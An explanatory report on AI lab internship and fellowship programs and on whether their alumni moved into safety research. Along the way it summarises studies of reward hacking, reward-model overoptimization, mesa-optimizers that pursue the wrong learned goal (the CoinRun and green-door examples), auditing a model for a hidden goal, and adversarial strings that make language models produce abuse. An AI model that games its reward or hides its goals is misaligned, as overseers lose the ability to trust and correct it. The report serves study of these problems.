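For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good score, even in the maze that none of the methods had seen. Mirage was the exception. The researchers had designed it to match the true reward everywhere except at one spot behind the wall, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. The test sampled moves from an agent acting at random, which rarely reached that spot, so EPIC did not detect the difference. When the sample also included moves by an expert, which got the agent around the wall more often, the distance rose to 0.40. EPIC can detect a fault only in situations that the sample covers, and the older method of watching an agent is likewise limited to the situations the agent encounters.

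Gleave and his co-authors also proved that an agent following the best policy for the wrong reward function loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) in true reward. D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards, γ is the discount factor, and K is large when the sample underrepresents moves that the agents would make. The maximum loss therefore shrinks to zero as the EPIC distance does.

Gleave later co-wrote *STARC* (2023), which found this guarantee inadequate because EPIC doesn't limit the loss as a share of what the agent could have earned. People usually care about that share, since losing five points matters much more when the maximum is six than when it is a thousand. Some pairs of reward functions also have an EPIC distance above zero even though they rank every possible policy in the same order. A small distance is good evidence that a reward is right, as the maze results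 suggest, but it can't certify that a system is safe.

### Asking about behavior that has not happened

The 2017 method could also fail in situations unlike the ones people had judged. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he wanted to know when a system should ask for more feedback, and about which parts of its behavior. Reddy's internship project addressed this question. By December 2019, Leike led one of three teams in DeepMind's technical AGI group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

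Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking people about hypothetical situations that the agent generated. They illustrated the idea with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can stay on the current track or divert to another, and there may be people on either. Suppose one driver wants to minimize deaths and another refuses to cause a death by diverting the train. They act alike whenever one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it, so watching them in those cases doesn't show which rule each follows. Someone has to ask them about the rare case in which the current track has more people but the other is not empty.

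Their method, ReQueST, looks for such cases automatically:

1. An agent moves around at random, and a neural network learns from the record how the environment works.
2. The method uses this network to invent short sequences of behavior. A user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Several reward networks train on the labels. The method then invents new sequences, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.
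4. An agent is let loose in the environment and plans ahead to earn the reward that the networks predict.

The method generates four kinds of sequence. The first shows behavior for which the reward networks' predictions differ, because the user's answer will probably improve the predictions. The second shows behavior with a very high predicted reward, which exposes reward hacking, where behavior scores well without being what the user wants. The third shows behavior with a very low predicted reward, since ordinary experience may contain few unsafe states. The fourth shows behavior unlike anything the user has labeled so far. A separate setting controls how realistic the sequences must be.

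In one test, an agent had to reach a target region while avoiding a trap. It started in the corner near the target during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, afterward. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state without entering one during reward learning, and the finished agent never fell into the trap. Agents trained by two other methods, which were limited to feedback on places the agent had been, failed 75 percent of the time.

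This comparison favored ReQueST because the researchers had deliberately put the trap where the other methods would rarely encounter it, and they noted that the result was unsurprising. A car-racing video game was a fairer test because the starting conditions were the same during and after training. ReQueST did better there too, mainly because the other methods' queries covered too narrow a range of situations and seldom included driving off the road.

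In the navigation task, the method had to be able to generate impossible journeys, or it would never have produced queries about the trap. In the racing game, however, it worked best when the generated driving was fully realistic.

All the "users" in these experiments were programs that applied the true reward, so the experiments don't show whether people could reliably label strange imagined scenes. ReQueST also doesn't remove all the danger from learning, because the agent starts by moving around at random and may enter unsafe states. The researchers suggested using an expert's safe demonstrations instead, and argued that one round of exploration could be reused for many later tasks.

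Both papers built on the team's research. Both interns were first authors and worked with Leike and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The main work took a few months, but publication took longer. Gleave's internship ended in October 2019, his paper appeared in June 2020, and ICLR published it in 2021.

### Hubinger's path

Hubinger came to OpenAI by a less common route. He had been programming since middle school, created Coconut, a programming language that others adopted, and interned as a software engineer at Ripple, Yelp and Google. Halfway through his degree at Harvey Mudd College, he began to run the student club for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. He met people from MIRI at one of the movement's conferences, and they invited him to do a programming internship, as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner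 Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*.

Hubinger's MIRI internship was mostly engineering, but during it he also attended MIRI's summer program for people who wanted to try safety research. His CV dates the internship to the summer of 2017, the same months as his Google internship. The summer of 2018 is more likely, because that is the first year he lists for the summer program.

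At the program he became interested in a problem then called "optimization daemons". Training selects a model because it does well on the training examples, but this does not show what the model is aiming at. Suppose a model learns to solve mazes by looking at the whole maze and searching for a route to some goal. If every training maze had a green door at its exit, the model might be searching for green doors. It would solve every training maze but go to the wrong place in a maze with a green door somewhere else.

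Hubinger and four others wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* about this problem. They used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a model that runs its own search. "Inner alignment" is Hubinger's term for making that model's goal match the one it was trained for. "Outer alignment", which Gleave and Reddy were working on, means choosing a goal worth training for.

Hubinger started at OpenAI in June 2019, the month the paper came out. The paper had already put him in touch with Christiano, who invited him to apply. Hubinger had graduated in May, so he met the rule about final-year students, and he had a first-author paper.

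He spent his summer at OpenAI doing theoretical work under Christiano on topics such as "amplification", which means training an AI system to do what a large group of people would do if they worked together on parts of a problem. He also published two analyses online. In one, he examined whether researchers could catch a model with the wrong goal by searching for inputs that would make it misbehave, or by using tools that show what happens inside it. In the other, he took up a question Christiano had posed long before, whether the smallest circuit that can perform a task might still be dangerous.

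In November 2019 Hubinger joined MIRI as a research fellow. By his own account, he did much the same kind of research there as at OpenAI. But he differed from many of his new colleagues over what future AI would look like. Christiano's approach, "prosaic" alignment, starts from the assumption that advanced AI will be a larger version of present machine learning. Many people at MIRI thought such systems were very unlikely to be aligned and that researchers should look for another way to build AI. Hubinger agreed that inner alignment was the main obstacle but was more hopeful about overcoming it, and said working with Christiano had influenced his view.

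His main paper from his first year at MIRI followed from that view. It compared 11 proposals for using existing machine-learning methods to build safe advanced AI. For each, he asked whether it would give the system the right goal, whether the system would adopt that goal, and whether the result could compete with less careful approaches on cost and performance.

Hubinger later moved to Anthropic, and his forum profile lists his job as Head of Alignment Stress-Testing. His work there in 2025 included tests of whether auditors could discover a hidden goal in a language model, a problem close to the one he had studied as a student. In September 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) called him the company's alignment science lead and reported that he agreed with the departing researcher.

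### What the internships added

It is hard to argue that OpenAI made Hubinger a safety researcher, because before he arrived he had chosen the field, found the problem he would work on for years and written a paper about it. MIRI already knew him and might well have hired him anyway. OpenAI did give him a few months with a researcher whose outlook he largely adopted. That may have mattered later, since Anthropic builds the kind of system that prosaic alignment is about, but his published accounts don't make clear how much.

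Gleave was also committed to AI safety before his first internship. In 2018 he had co-written workshop papers on using people's behavior to infer what they want, and he had helped design a Berkeley course on the safety and control of AGI. DeepMind gave him a project close to these interests and experienced colleagues to work with. He kept working on reward functions for years afterward, with Irving during the second internship and then with his own students. His PhD supervisor at Berkeley, Stuart Russell, also co-wrote the paper from the first internship, so the internship was partly an extension of Gleave's doctorate.

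Nanda, by contrast, was choosing between quantitative finance and a master's in mathematics when he finished his degree in 2020. He had read about the risks of AI for years but did not know how to work on them, or whether he wanted to. He talked to an adviser at 80,000 Hours, which put him in touch with safety researchers and helped him find an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute. He also interned at DeepMind and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI within about a year.

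By the end of that year, Nanda had decided that the risk from powerful AI was one of the most important problems of the century and that he could see himself working on it for a long time. He then joined Anthropic to study interpretability under Chris Olah. He left after a few months to work independently, which went well, although he thinks he was lucky and does not recommend it to everyone. Leike had warned in 2018 that people who worked independently early on tended not to succeed, but Nanda had worked with experienced researchers first. He joined DeepMind in 2022 expecting to be an individual researcher, and told 80,000 Hours that he took over the team a few months later because its leader stepped down.

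Nanda's internships probably changed his career, since he began them undecided and finished with a plan. It is unclear how much DeepMind contributed to this. He credits the year as a whole, and he has not said on his website what he worked on at DeepMind or with whom. 80,000 Hours also had a reason to tell his story, because it shows the charity's own advice working. A careers charity is less likely to feature people who tried three safety internships and went back to finance.

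Contacts helped both interns who lacked standard credentials. Christiano invited Hubinger to apply, and 80,000 Hours introduced Nanda to people in the field. A graduate with the same ability but no link to effective altruism or to safety researchers would have had to meet the published requirements, which were first-author papers at OpenAI and, at least by 2023, a PhD in progress at DeepMind.

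## The OpenAI Fellows program, from 2018

OpenAI's internships suited students who had already done research. In 2018 the lab started a separate Fellows program for people who wanted to become AI researchers but, as it wrote that May, "do not have a formal background in the field". Fellows spent six months as paid apprentices on one of the lab's research teams. The program was half as long as the Google Brain Residency and much smaller, with six people in each of its first two classes. OpenAI planned from the start to hire from the program.

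### Two months of study, four of research

In the first two months, Fellows worked through a curriculum that OpenAI's researchers had written, learned about the lab's current projects and wrote a proposal for a research project. They spent the other four months on that project, with an OpenAI researcher as mentor. A Fellow who chose badly could lose most of the research time, while a Google resident whose first project failed still had most of a year to try others.

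In its May 2018 call for the class starting that September, OpenAI asked applicants to show their interest in AI research through past projects or "evidence of significant self-study". It did not ask for publications or require a degree. It had room for up to six Fellows, reviewed applications as they arrived, warned that it might close early, and promised answers by July 31. It gave no figure for pay but said it would be about the same as at "selective Bay Area software internships". That was probably good money for a recent graduate and a pay cut for an experienced engineer or trader.

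OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could join full-time afterward. This makes its later hiring figures less impressive than they look, because people who planned to go elsewhere had a worse chance of getting in.

OpenAI turned part of the curriculum into a free online course, *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, released in November 2018. Deep reinforcement learning means training a neural network by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The course consists of code examples, exercises, documentation and tutorials. It starts with the simplest version of policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely if it led to a good result and less likely if it led to a bad one, and works up to the algorithms researchers were using at the time. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, lists the course among the teaching materials on his page *Stuff I've Done* and says he led a workshop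 on it at OpenAI in 2019.

The course let anyone study some of what a Fellow learned in the first two months, though without a mentor or OpenAI's computers. The safety section of its reading list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 human-feedback paper. If the Fellows read similar material, they knew some of the lab's safety research before they wrote their proposals.

### The summer 2018 class

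OpenAI named the six members of the first class when their projects ended in December 2018. All six had written or contributed to papers, and OpenAI hired "a number of" them but did not say how many.

| Fellow | Background | Work as a Fellow | On a safety subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam McCandlish | Doctorate in theoretical physics | Predicting the best batch size for training | No |
| Karl Cobbe | Unconfirmed | Measuring whether game-playing agents generalize | No, but close |
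| Yilun Du | Studied at MIT | Energy-based models, among other work | Partly |
| Xingyou Song | Unconfirmed | Agents that rely on irrelevant details | Partly |
| Josh Meier | Studied chemistry and computer science at Harvard | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Johannes Otterbach | Physicist at a quantum-computing company | Unconfirmed | Unknown |

Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, wrote that Otterbach and McCandlish had each gone "from a machine learning beginner to core OpenAI contributor". That is hard to reconcile with Otterbach's record. In December 2017 he was the first author of a paper from his employer, Rigetti, on using a quantum computer for clustering, a machine-learning task in which a program sorts unlabeled data into groups. McCandlish fits the description better, since his doctorate at Stanford had nothing to do with neural networks. But he had years of research experience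 and knew far more mathematics than most machine-learning papers require. It would have been fairer to call both men "new to AI research" than beginners.

Du's project touched on safety without being about it. He worked on energy-based models, which give every possible image a number called its energy. Training lowers the energy of realistic images and raises that of others. To generate an image, the program starts with random noise and changes it in small steps that reduce the energy. Such models were hard to train, and Du worked on making the training stable and on a larger scale. He told OpenAI that his models could fill in missing parts of images and did unusually well on data unlike their training data. The paper he published with Igor Mordatch, an OpenAI researcher, was mostly about generating images, but it also reported tests of the models' robustness to adversarial examples, which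 is a safety subject.

Song later published a paper, partly based on his work as a Fellow, about agents that rely on the wrong things on the screen. For example, an agent playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* responded to the timer and the clouds because both change as the player advances, but neither would help it on a level with different scenery.

### How large a batch is worth using

McCandlish studied how many examples a neural network can usefully learn from in each step of training. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and works out how to change the network's weights to reduce the error on each one. It averages these changes to get the gradient, then uses it to adjust the weights. With a bigger batch, a lab can split each step among more machines, so the step uses more data but takes about the same time. At some point the extra data stops helping, and researchers had mostly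 found that point by trying many batch sizes.

With Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Dota team, which trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, McCandlish showed that a simple measurement could predict it. They published the result in December 2018 as *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Individual examples suggest different changes to the weights. If they disagree strongly, the average over a small batch is mostly noise. If they nearly agree, a small batch is enough.
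2. The "gradient noise scale" measures this disagreement. In its simplest form it is N = tr(Σ)/|G|². G is the true gradient, the average over all possible examples, and |G| is its length. The term tr(Σ) is the total variance of the individual examples' gradients around G.
3. If the program always takes the best step size for its batch, a step with a batch of B examples achieves a share 1/(1 + N/B) of the progress that a perfectly accurate gradient would allow.

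Suppose the noise scale N is 1,000. A batch of 100 gets about 9 percent of the possible progress per step and a batch of 200 about 17 percent, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. But a batch of 10,000 already gets 91 percent, and doubling it uses twice as much data to reach only 95 percent. A batch size near the noise scale is a reasonable compromise.

A similar rule describes a whole training run. If S is the number of steps needed to reach a given score, and E the number of examples, then

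(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1,

where S_min and E_min are the smallest numbers of steps and examples that could ever suffice. A lab can save time by using more data, or save data by taking longer, but it can't have the minimum of both. At the balanced point it uses twice the minimum of each. This is what McCandlish meant when he told OpenAI that the tradeoff "between experience and training time" is predictable.

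The team checked the prediction by training networks with many batch sizes on image recognition, language modeling, Atari games and Dota. The noise scale roughly predicted the useful batch size for each task, from tens of thousands of examples for a large image collection to millions for Dota. The prediction is only rough, partly because the noise scale grows as the network improves, so the best batch size at the start of a run is too small by the end.

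None of this was safety work. The result helped labs train larger models faster, and OpenAI presented it as removing a possible limit on the growth of AI systems. Some people who work on safety argue that being able to predict AI progress helps people prepare for it. Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, had helped start OpenAI's safety team, but the paper was not about alignment, oversight or any of the other listed subjects.

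### Levels the agent has never seen

Cobbe's project addressed a flaw in how reinforcement-learning researchers tested their agents. They usually trained an agent on a game and then tested it on the same game, often on the same levels. A high score might therefore mean that the agent had learned to play, or only that it had memorized which buttons to press. In most other branches of machine learning, researchers test a model on data that was not used to train it.

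Cobbe and four colleagues, including John Schulman, built a game called CoinRun to separate the two. The player runs and jumps past enemies, saws and pits to reach a coin at the far right of the level. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many as they want. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an almost unlimited supply, then tested every agent on levels it had not seen.

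*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, published in December 2018, reported that agents memorized their training levels far more than people had assumed. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even with 16,000. Larger networks improved generalization, as did standard techniques from image recognition that reinforcement learning researchers had largely neglected, such as covering random patches of the screen during training. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels did best on new ones, because they rarely saw the same level twice and so could not rely on memorization.

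On balance, Cobbe's project was not safety work at the time, though this is a closer call than for McCandlish's. An agent that fails in an unfamiliar situation has a robustness problem, which is a safety concern. But Cobbe's test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they were new to the agent but similar to what it had seen. He was measuring how well agents learn, and the obvious use for the measurement was to build better agents.

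Safety researchers soon used the game too. In 2021 Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the enemies and saws, so they had kept their skill, but they had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward in training. This is very close to Hubinger's problem of the maze and the green door.

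### The fall class and later ones

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it had hired all six Fellows from the second class, which began in the fall, a higher share than from the first. Their backgrounds included classical music, statistics and mathematics, and OpenAI again described them as former beginners.

The full list of the six is unconfirmed. One was almost certainly Christine McLeavey (formerly Payne), a classical pianist. According to Girl Geek X's *Christine McLeavey*, she took part in both the Scholars and Fellows programs and later managed OpenAI's Multimodal team. Kamal Ndousse and Jonathan Ward, who also started as Scholars, may have become Fellows in later classes.

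Another possible member is the subject of The Org's *Mikhail P*, which lists them in OpenAI's fellowship program from October 2018. They had a doctorate in quantum chemistry, but had also co-founded a company and worked there as a machine-learning researcher.

Mark Chen may have been a third Fellow. Innovators Under 35's *Mark Chen* (2025) records that he joined OpenAI in 2018, but no confirmed source shows whether he came through the program. He wasn't a beginner either, since MIT Technology Review's *Mark Chen* says he had been a quantitative trader at firms including Jane Street, where he built machine-learning algorithms for trading shares and futures. At OpenAI he adapted the transformer, a type of network that had worked well on text, to images. He became chief research officer in March 2025, and OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) describes him as responsible for advancing both "capability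 and safety". Because that job covers all of the company's research, he would not count as a lasting safety researcher even if he were confirmed to have been a Fellow.

If these people were Fellows, the fall class looks much like the summer one. Several members had changed fields, but some had already worked in machine learning, and at most a few could be called beginners.

OpenAI planned at least two more classes. The third was due to run from February 4 to August 2, 2019, and its advertised requirements were slightly stricter. OpenAI now wanted "previous research project experience", though it still accepted past projects or self-study as evidence of interest. In May 2019 it was taking applications for another class starting in July. The members of both classes, and what became of them, are unconfirmed.

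### The case of Jacob Hilton

Jacob Hilton is the possible Fellow who matters most for safety. He is now a researcher and the executive director at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies theory for understanding neural networks from the inside, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training program for safety researchers. He has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and used to work at OpenAI. According to LLMpeople's *Jacob Hilton*, an unreviewed profile, he worked at Jane Street before OpenAI.

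Jacob Hilton may have been a Fellow. He was a mathematician with no machine-learning papers, the sort of person the fall class took, and the dates fit. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a paper on set theory in 2016 and then nothing until December 2019, when he, Cobbe, Schulman and Christopher Hesse published a set of games that extended the idea behind CoinRun. But nothing on these pages shows that he was a Fellow, and he could have joined OpenAI as an ordinary employee in 2019, so the counts exclude him.

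His career shows how someone could move from OpenAI's general research to safety. He first worked on reinforcement learning with Cobbe and Schulman. In November 2020 he and four researchers, including Chris Olah, published *Understanding RL Vision*, an interpretability paper that tried to find out what an agent trained on Cobbe's game CoinRun was looking at. They identified parts of the network that responded to coins, enemies and saws. To check their understanding of these parts, they edited the network so that it could no longer detect one kind of hazard, and the agent then fell victim to that hazard more often.

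Olah left for Anthropic soon afterward. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Hilton wrote that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the Anthropic split. Hilton's papers from 2021 and 2022 are mostly about whether language models tell the truth and how to train them with human feedback. They include *TruthfulQA*, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly, and the paper on InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike were among his co-authors on the InstructGPT paper.

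In one of these papers, Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a failure that safety researchers had long worried about, which occurs when a language model is optimized too strongly against a reward network that only imperfectly copies people's judgment. Collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward network in place of people and trained smaller networks to imitate it. They then selected or trained for answers that the small networks scored highly, and checked how the gold network scored them.

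At first both scores rose. Then the gold score started to fall while the small network's score kept rising. The authors found that simple formulas described the gold score. One way to use a reward network is to generate many answers and keep the one it scores highest, and for this method the formula was

R = d(α − βd).

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward network. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the chosen answers are worse than answers picked at random. Larger reward networks allowed more optimization before quality fell. The study's weakness is that its gold scores come from a network, not a person. The formulas describe how one network's errors lower the scores given by another, and human judgment may behave differently.

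By mid-2023 Hilton was at ARC, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. One of ARC's aims is to predict a network's behavior from its internal structure more accurately than is possible by running it on random inputs. Random tests are a poor way to find a disastrous failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

If Hilton did enter as a Fellow in September 2018, he would clearly count as a lasting safety researcher. He would be a borderline case on the two-year question, because *Understanding RL Vision* appeared about 26 months after the class began and he must have started the work some time earlier.

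### Where the first class went

Five years after the summer class began was around the middle of 2023. The table gives each member's answers to the two later questions.

| Fellow | Safety work within two years? | Main work after five years? | Latest known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCandlish | No | Unclear | Co-founder of Anthropic, with a focus on training models |
| Cobbe | No | Unclear | Research on reasoning models at OpenAI, 2024 |
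| Du | Partly | No | Professor at Harvard |
| Song | Partly | No | Researcher at Google |
| Meier | Unconfirmed | No | Co-founder of Chai Discovery, which uses AI to design drugs |
| Otterbach | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Machine-learning research in Germany |

Du did a PhD at MIT and kept working on generative models, including ways for robots to use them to plan. Song went to Google, where much of his research has been on automatically tuning other systems. Meier joined Facebook's AI lab, helped build language models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and later moved into designing antibodies. Otterbach went to Merantix, an AI company in Berlin. These are successful careers in AI research, the outcome OpenAI had designed the program to produce. Du and Song were also the two members whose Fellows projects came closest to safety, so early exposure to the subject does not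 seem to have strongly predicted later work on it.

McCandlish stayed at OpenAI and kept working with Kaplan and Amodei. In January 2020 he and Kaplan led a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that a language model's error falls predictably as its size, data and computing power increase. A year later all three helped found Anthropic. McCandlish has since co-authored many of its papers on human feedback and interpretability.

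It is hard to say whether safety was his main work in 2023. That autumn he took charge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models are, and he held the post for about a year. But by the end of that period he was also chief technology officer, and in 2025 he became chief architect, a job centered on training large models. Neither running a company nor general model training counts as safety work, so on a strict reading safety was probably not his main work. His papers make this uncertain enough that he is left out of the counts, though he is perhaps the Fellow with the most influence on a safety-focused company.

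Cobbe is an uncertain case for a different reason. After several years working on games, he began training language models to do mathematics. In 2021 he led a paper on training one network to solve word problems and a second, a "verifier", to rate the solutions. The system generated many solutions to each problem and chose the one the verifier rated highest. He also contributed to WebGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to answer questions by searching the web.

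In May 2023, about five years after the first class began, Cobbe was the last-named author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The paper compared feedback on only a solution's final answer with feedback on every line of its reasoning. Feedback on every line worked better, and the researchers argued that it was also safer because it rewards a model for reasoning that people approve of, rather than for reaching the right answer by a bad route. The paper counts as safety work because it studies how to gather feedback. But the same research helped make models better at mathematics, and in 2024 OpenAI credited Cobbe as a contributor to o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. One paper isn't enough to establish what his main work was, so the counts also exclude him.

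### Reaching safety from another topic

OpenAI advertised multi-agent reinforcement learning, generative models and robotics, "and others", as topics for Fellows. Applicants didn't need to mention safety, and no confirmed Fellow is known to have arrived with a safety project in mind. Those who moved into safety seem to have done so through the people they worked with. McCandlish wrote the batch-size paper with two of his later Anthropic co-founders. Cobbe and Hilton both worked for years with Schulman, whose research moved from games to language models and human feedback.

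In 2018, a small safety team did OpenAI's human-feedback research. By 2022, when the InstructGPT paper appeared with 20 authors, the company was using this research to make its products, and a researcher could end up working on it without deciding to change fields.

Hilton wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that some employees came to care about reducing existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future, only after they joined. He was describing OpenAI's staff in general and gave no numbers. For a Fellow who arrived with no view on the subject, being hired afterwards may have mattered more than anything in the six-month program, because it kept the person among colleagues who worked on safety every day. The same job could just as easily lead to work on image generation or music, as it did for McLeavey.

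## The OpenAI Scholars program, 2018–2021

OpenAI used the Fellows program to hire people, but it started the Scholars program in the same year to widen the range of people who work in AI. Scholars had to belong to a group underrepresented in science and engineering. They received a stipend and a mentor, studied deep learning full-time for a few months and published a project of their own. OpenAI (2018) hoped that some of them would join the company, but wrote in its March announcement that it wanted the program to "improve diversity in the field at large".

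OpenAI did not ask for an interest in safety in any of the four calls for applications. The program could have met its own goals even if no Scholar had gone into safety.

OpenAI thought the existing routes excluded some people. Residencies and its own Fellows program took longer and expected some machine-learning experience, and people with families could not always move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Scholars could work from home in any US time zone, as long as they were already allowed to work in the country. In Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* (2018), Larissa Schiavo, who led the program, suggested that people of color were more likely to become engineers than to spend five years in a PhD program. If so, a lab that recruited mainly people with doctorates would miss many of them.

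### Pay and entry requirements

The program became longer and better paid with almost every class.

| Class | Dates | Stipend | Total per Scholar | Applicants | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | June–August 2018 | $7,500 a month for 3 months | $22,500 | More than 700 | 8 |
| 2019 | February–May 2019 | $7,500 a month for 3 months | $22,500 | 550 | 8 |
| 2020 | February–June 2020 | $8,500 a month for 4 months | $34,000 | Unknown | 7 |
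| 2021 | October 2020–April 2021 | $10,000 a month for 6 months | $60,000 | Unknown | 9 |

Every Scholar had a weekly video call with a mentor, who also answered questions by chat and helped design the project. The first two classes got $25,000 each in computing credits from Amazon, and the third got the same amount from Microsoft. For the second class, OpenAI (2018) added a guaranteed interview for a full-time job, but the terms OpenAI (2019) published a year later did not include one. The last class got recruiting support instead, along with money to attend a machine-learning conference.

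The entry requirements rose too. In 2018 applicants needed to be comfortable programming in Python and able to follow one article on calculus and another on linear algebra. OpenAI said it was open to all experience levels, and one of its selection criteria was whether the grant would help a person achieve something they otherwise couldn't. It dropped that criterion for the second class and added one for the ability to build a community. For the third class it required at least two years of software engineering experience.

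By July 2020, when OpenAI (2020) advertised the last class, it also asked for a strong background in mathematics, experience running an independent project, and a completed online course in deep learning before the first day. Applicants did not need professional experience in machine learning, but a complete beginner would have needed several months of preparation. Scholars in the later classes were therefore closer to being employable when they arrived, and the program deserves less of the credit for the jobs they got afterward.

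None of the original calls for Scholars required applicants to be enrolled in a degree, and the program's full-time study would have been hard to combine with one. But in a recorded information session that OpenAI (2025) later posted, the manager of its current residency said Scholars had been for people pursuing PhDs or other higher degrees.

### The first class and Nadja Rhodes's summer

OpenAI reviewed applications for the first class against a standard list of criteria and accepted about one in 88. For the second class, it accepted about one in 69 (OpenAI, 2019). Google had accepted about one in 80 for its first residency class, so OpenAI's program for newcomers was roughly as hard to get into as a program that trained researchers.

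Six of the first eight Scholars were women. They included a Navajo painter who also developed software, a former ballerina who had become a technology journalist, and a classical pianist with a physics degree from Princeton. OpenAI called the group "experienced software developers", which fits some members better than others. It fits Munashe Shumba, for example, who had been an engineer at Goldman Sachs, had led software development at Google, and had just founded a company that sold AI services.

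Nadja Rhodes, a software developer at Microsoft, is the clearest case of the Scholars program accepting someone whom several companies' AI residencies had turned down. She had already taken two online courses and thought that having some background helped.

In *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018), written for prospective applicants, Rhodes described 13 weeks of intensive study with "a touch of guidance". Each Scholar wrote a syllabus. Rhodes chose language processing, while others chose reinforcement learning or a broad survey of the field. Nearly everyone planned too much and had to cut back. Scholars worked about 40 hours a week, learning the basics before starting a final project, and blogged weekly about their progress. Rhodes found rebuilding published examples and running experiments more useful than reading textbooks.

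For her project she built a program that wrote commentary on songs. She collected about 20,000 music reviews, split them into 104,500 sentences, and trained a model to generate new sentences from a song's musical attributes. The program then posted its comments on Twitter.

Like many beginners, Rhodes didn't set any data aside for testing at the start, because she worried about having too little. By the final project she had worked with all her data too much to use any of it as a fair test, and she had no time to collect more. That year at OpenAI, Karl Cobbe was studying the same problem of testing on familiar data, in his case with game-playing agents. Rhodes also regretted writing no tests for her code and trying to build the final model all at once instead of in small steps.

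She thought the summer was worthwhile but warned applicants to expect little structure and "mild chaos at times". She wanted OpenAI to do more to prepare Scholars for the job market, with advice from people in the industry. The 2021 class had twice as much time, a set curriculum and help with recruiting, which addressed most of her complaints. OpenAI has not said whether feedback from Scholars led to the changes.

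### Projects on safety subjects

No project from the first class is known to have been about safety. Scholars evidently did not have to work on safety even if their mentor did. Geoffrey Irving, of OpenAI's safety team, mentored Dolapo Martins, whose stated interests were machines that learn language as children do and software for deciphering ancient scrolls.

OpenAI lists eight final projects from the second class, one of them in interpretability. For that project, Janet Brown applied activation atlases, maps of the features to which a network responds, to networks that generate images. The other projects covered subjects such as medical applications, question answering and robotics.

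According to OpenAI, three of the seven projects from 2020 were on safety. Pamela Mishkin studied universal adversarial perturbations in language models. These are alterations that fool a model on many inputs, whereas an ordinary adversarial example fools it on one. In a language model, the alteration might be a short string of odd words that makes the model produce abuse whatever the rest of the prompt is about. Such a string is more dangerous than a tailored attack because anyone who finds it can share it with people who know nothing about how the model works.

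Mishkin had spent several years working between government and business on how new technology could improve services. In *Getting Started @OpenAI*, Mishkin (2020) wrote that she wanted to learn "how safe language models are defined and built", although she knew almost nothing about deep learning for language. She also hoped to study bias, disinformation and jokes, and suspected that humor and deliberate falsehoods depart from normal language in similar ways. Her mentor, Alec Radford, gave her papers on whether the parts of a network that give some words more weight than others can explain its output. Unlike most people in OpenAI's early programs, Mishkin arrived with a stated interest in safety.

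Cobbe mentored Jorge Orbay, who tried to measure the interpretability of agents trained on Cobbe's game CoinRun. Interpretability is hard to quantify because researchers often judge by eye whether part of a network makes sense. Orbay finished about five months before Jacob Hilton and his colleagues published an interpretability study of a CoinRun agent. Alethea Power investigated how GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, represents grammar.

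The topics OpenAI (2021) listed for the last class include "AI safety" and summarization from human feedback. The second was already an important subject at OpenAI. Its *Learning to summarize with human feedback* had applied the 2017 feedback method to text, with people comparing summaries instead of video clips. The human judgments used in training were all about summaries of Reddit posts, but the model also wrote good summaries of news articles. Adjusted for length, people's ratings of these were higher than their ratings of human-written summaries of the same articles. This suggests that the reward network had learned something about good summaries in general.

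Other members of that class did work close to safety. Tyna Eloundou worked with data that mixed the behavior of several experts with different goals. On her website, she describes a method for separating these behaviors so that a user can steer a model toward one of them. The method is clearly relevant to controlling what a system does, but she presents it as a way of learning from mixed data, so it counts only partly as safety research.

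An unsigned blog post, *OpenAI Scholars Project* (2021), describes another project, on models that train on their own outputs. In ordinary training, a model's answers don't affect the examples it sees next. They do if, for instance, a language model's text spreads online and later ends up in its training data. In other cases the possible inputs are fixed, but the model influences which ones it gets. The post connects this work to how opinions spread between people. The researcher Danielle Ensign may have written it, but neither Ensign's authorship nor Ensign's membership in the Scholars class is confirmed.

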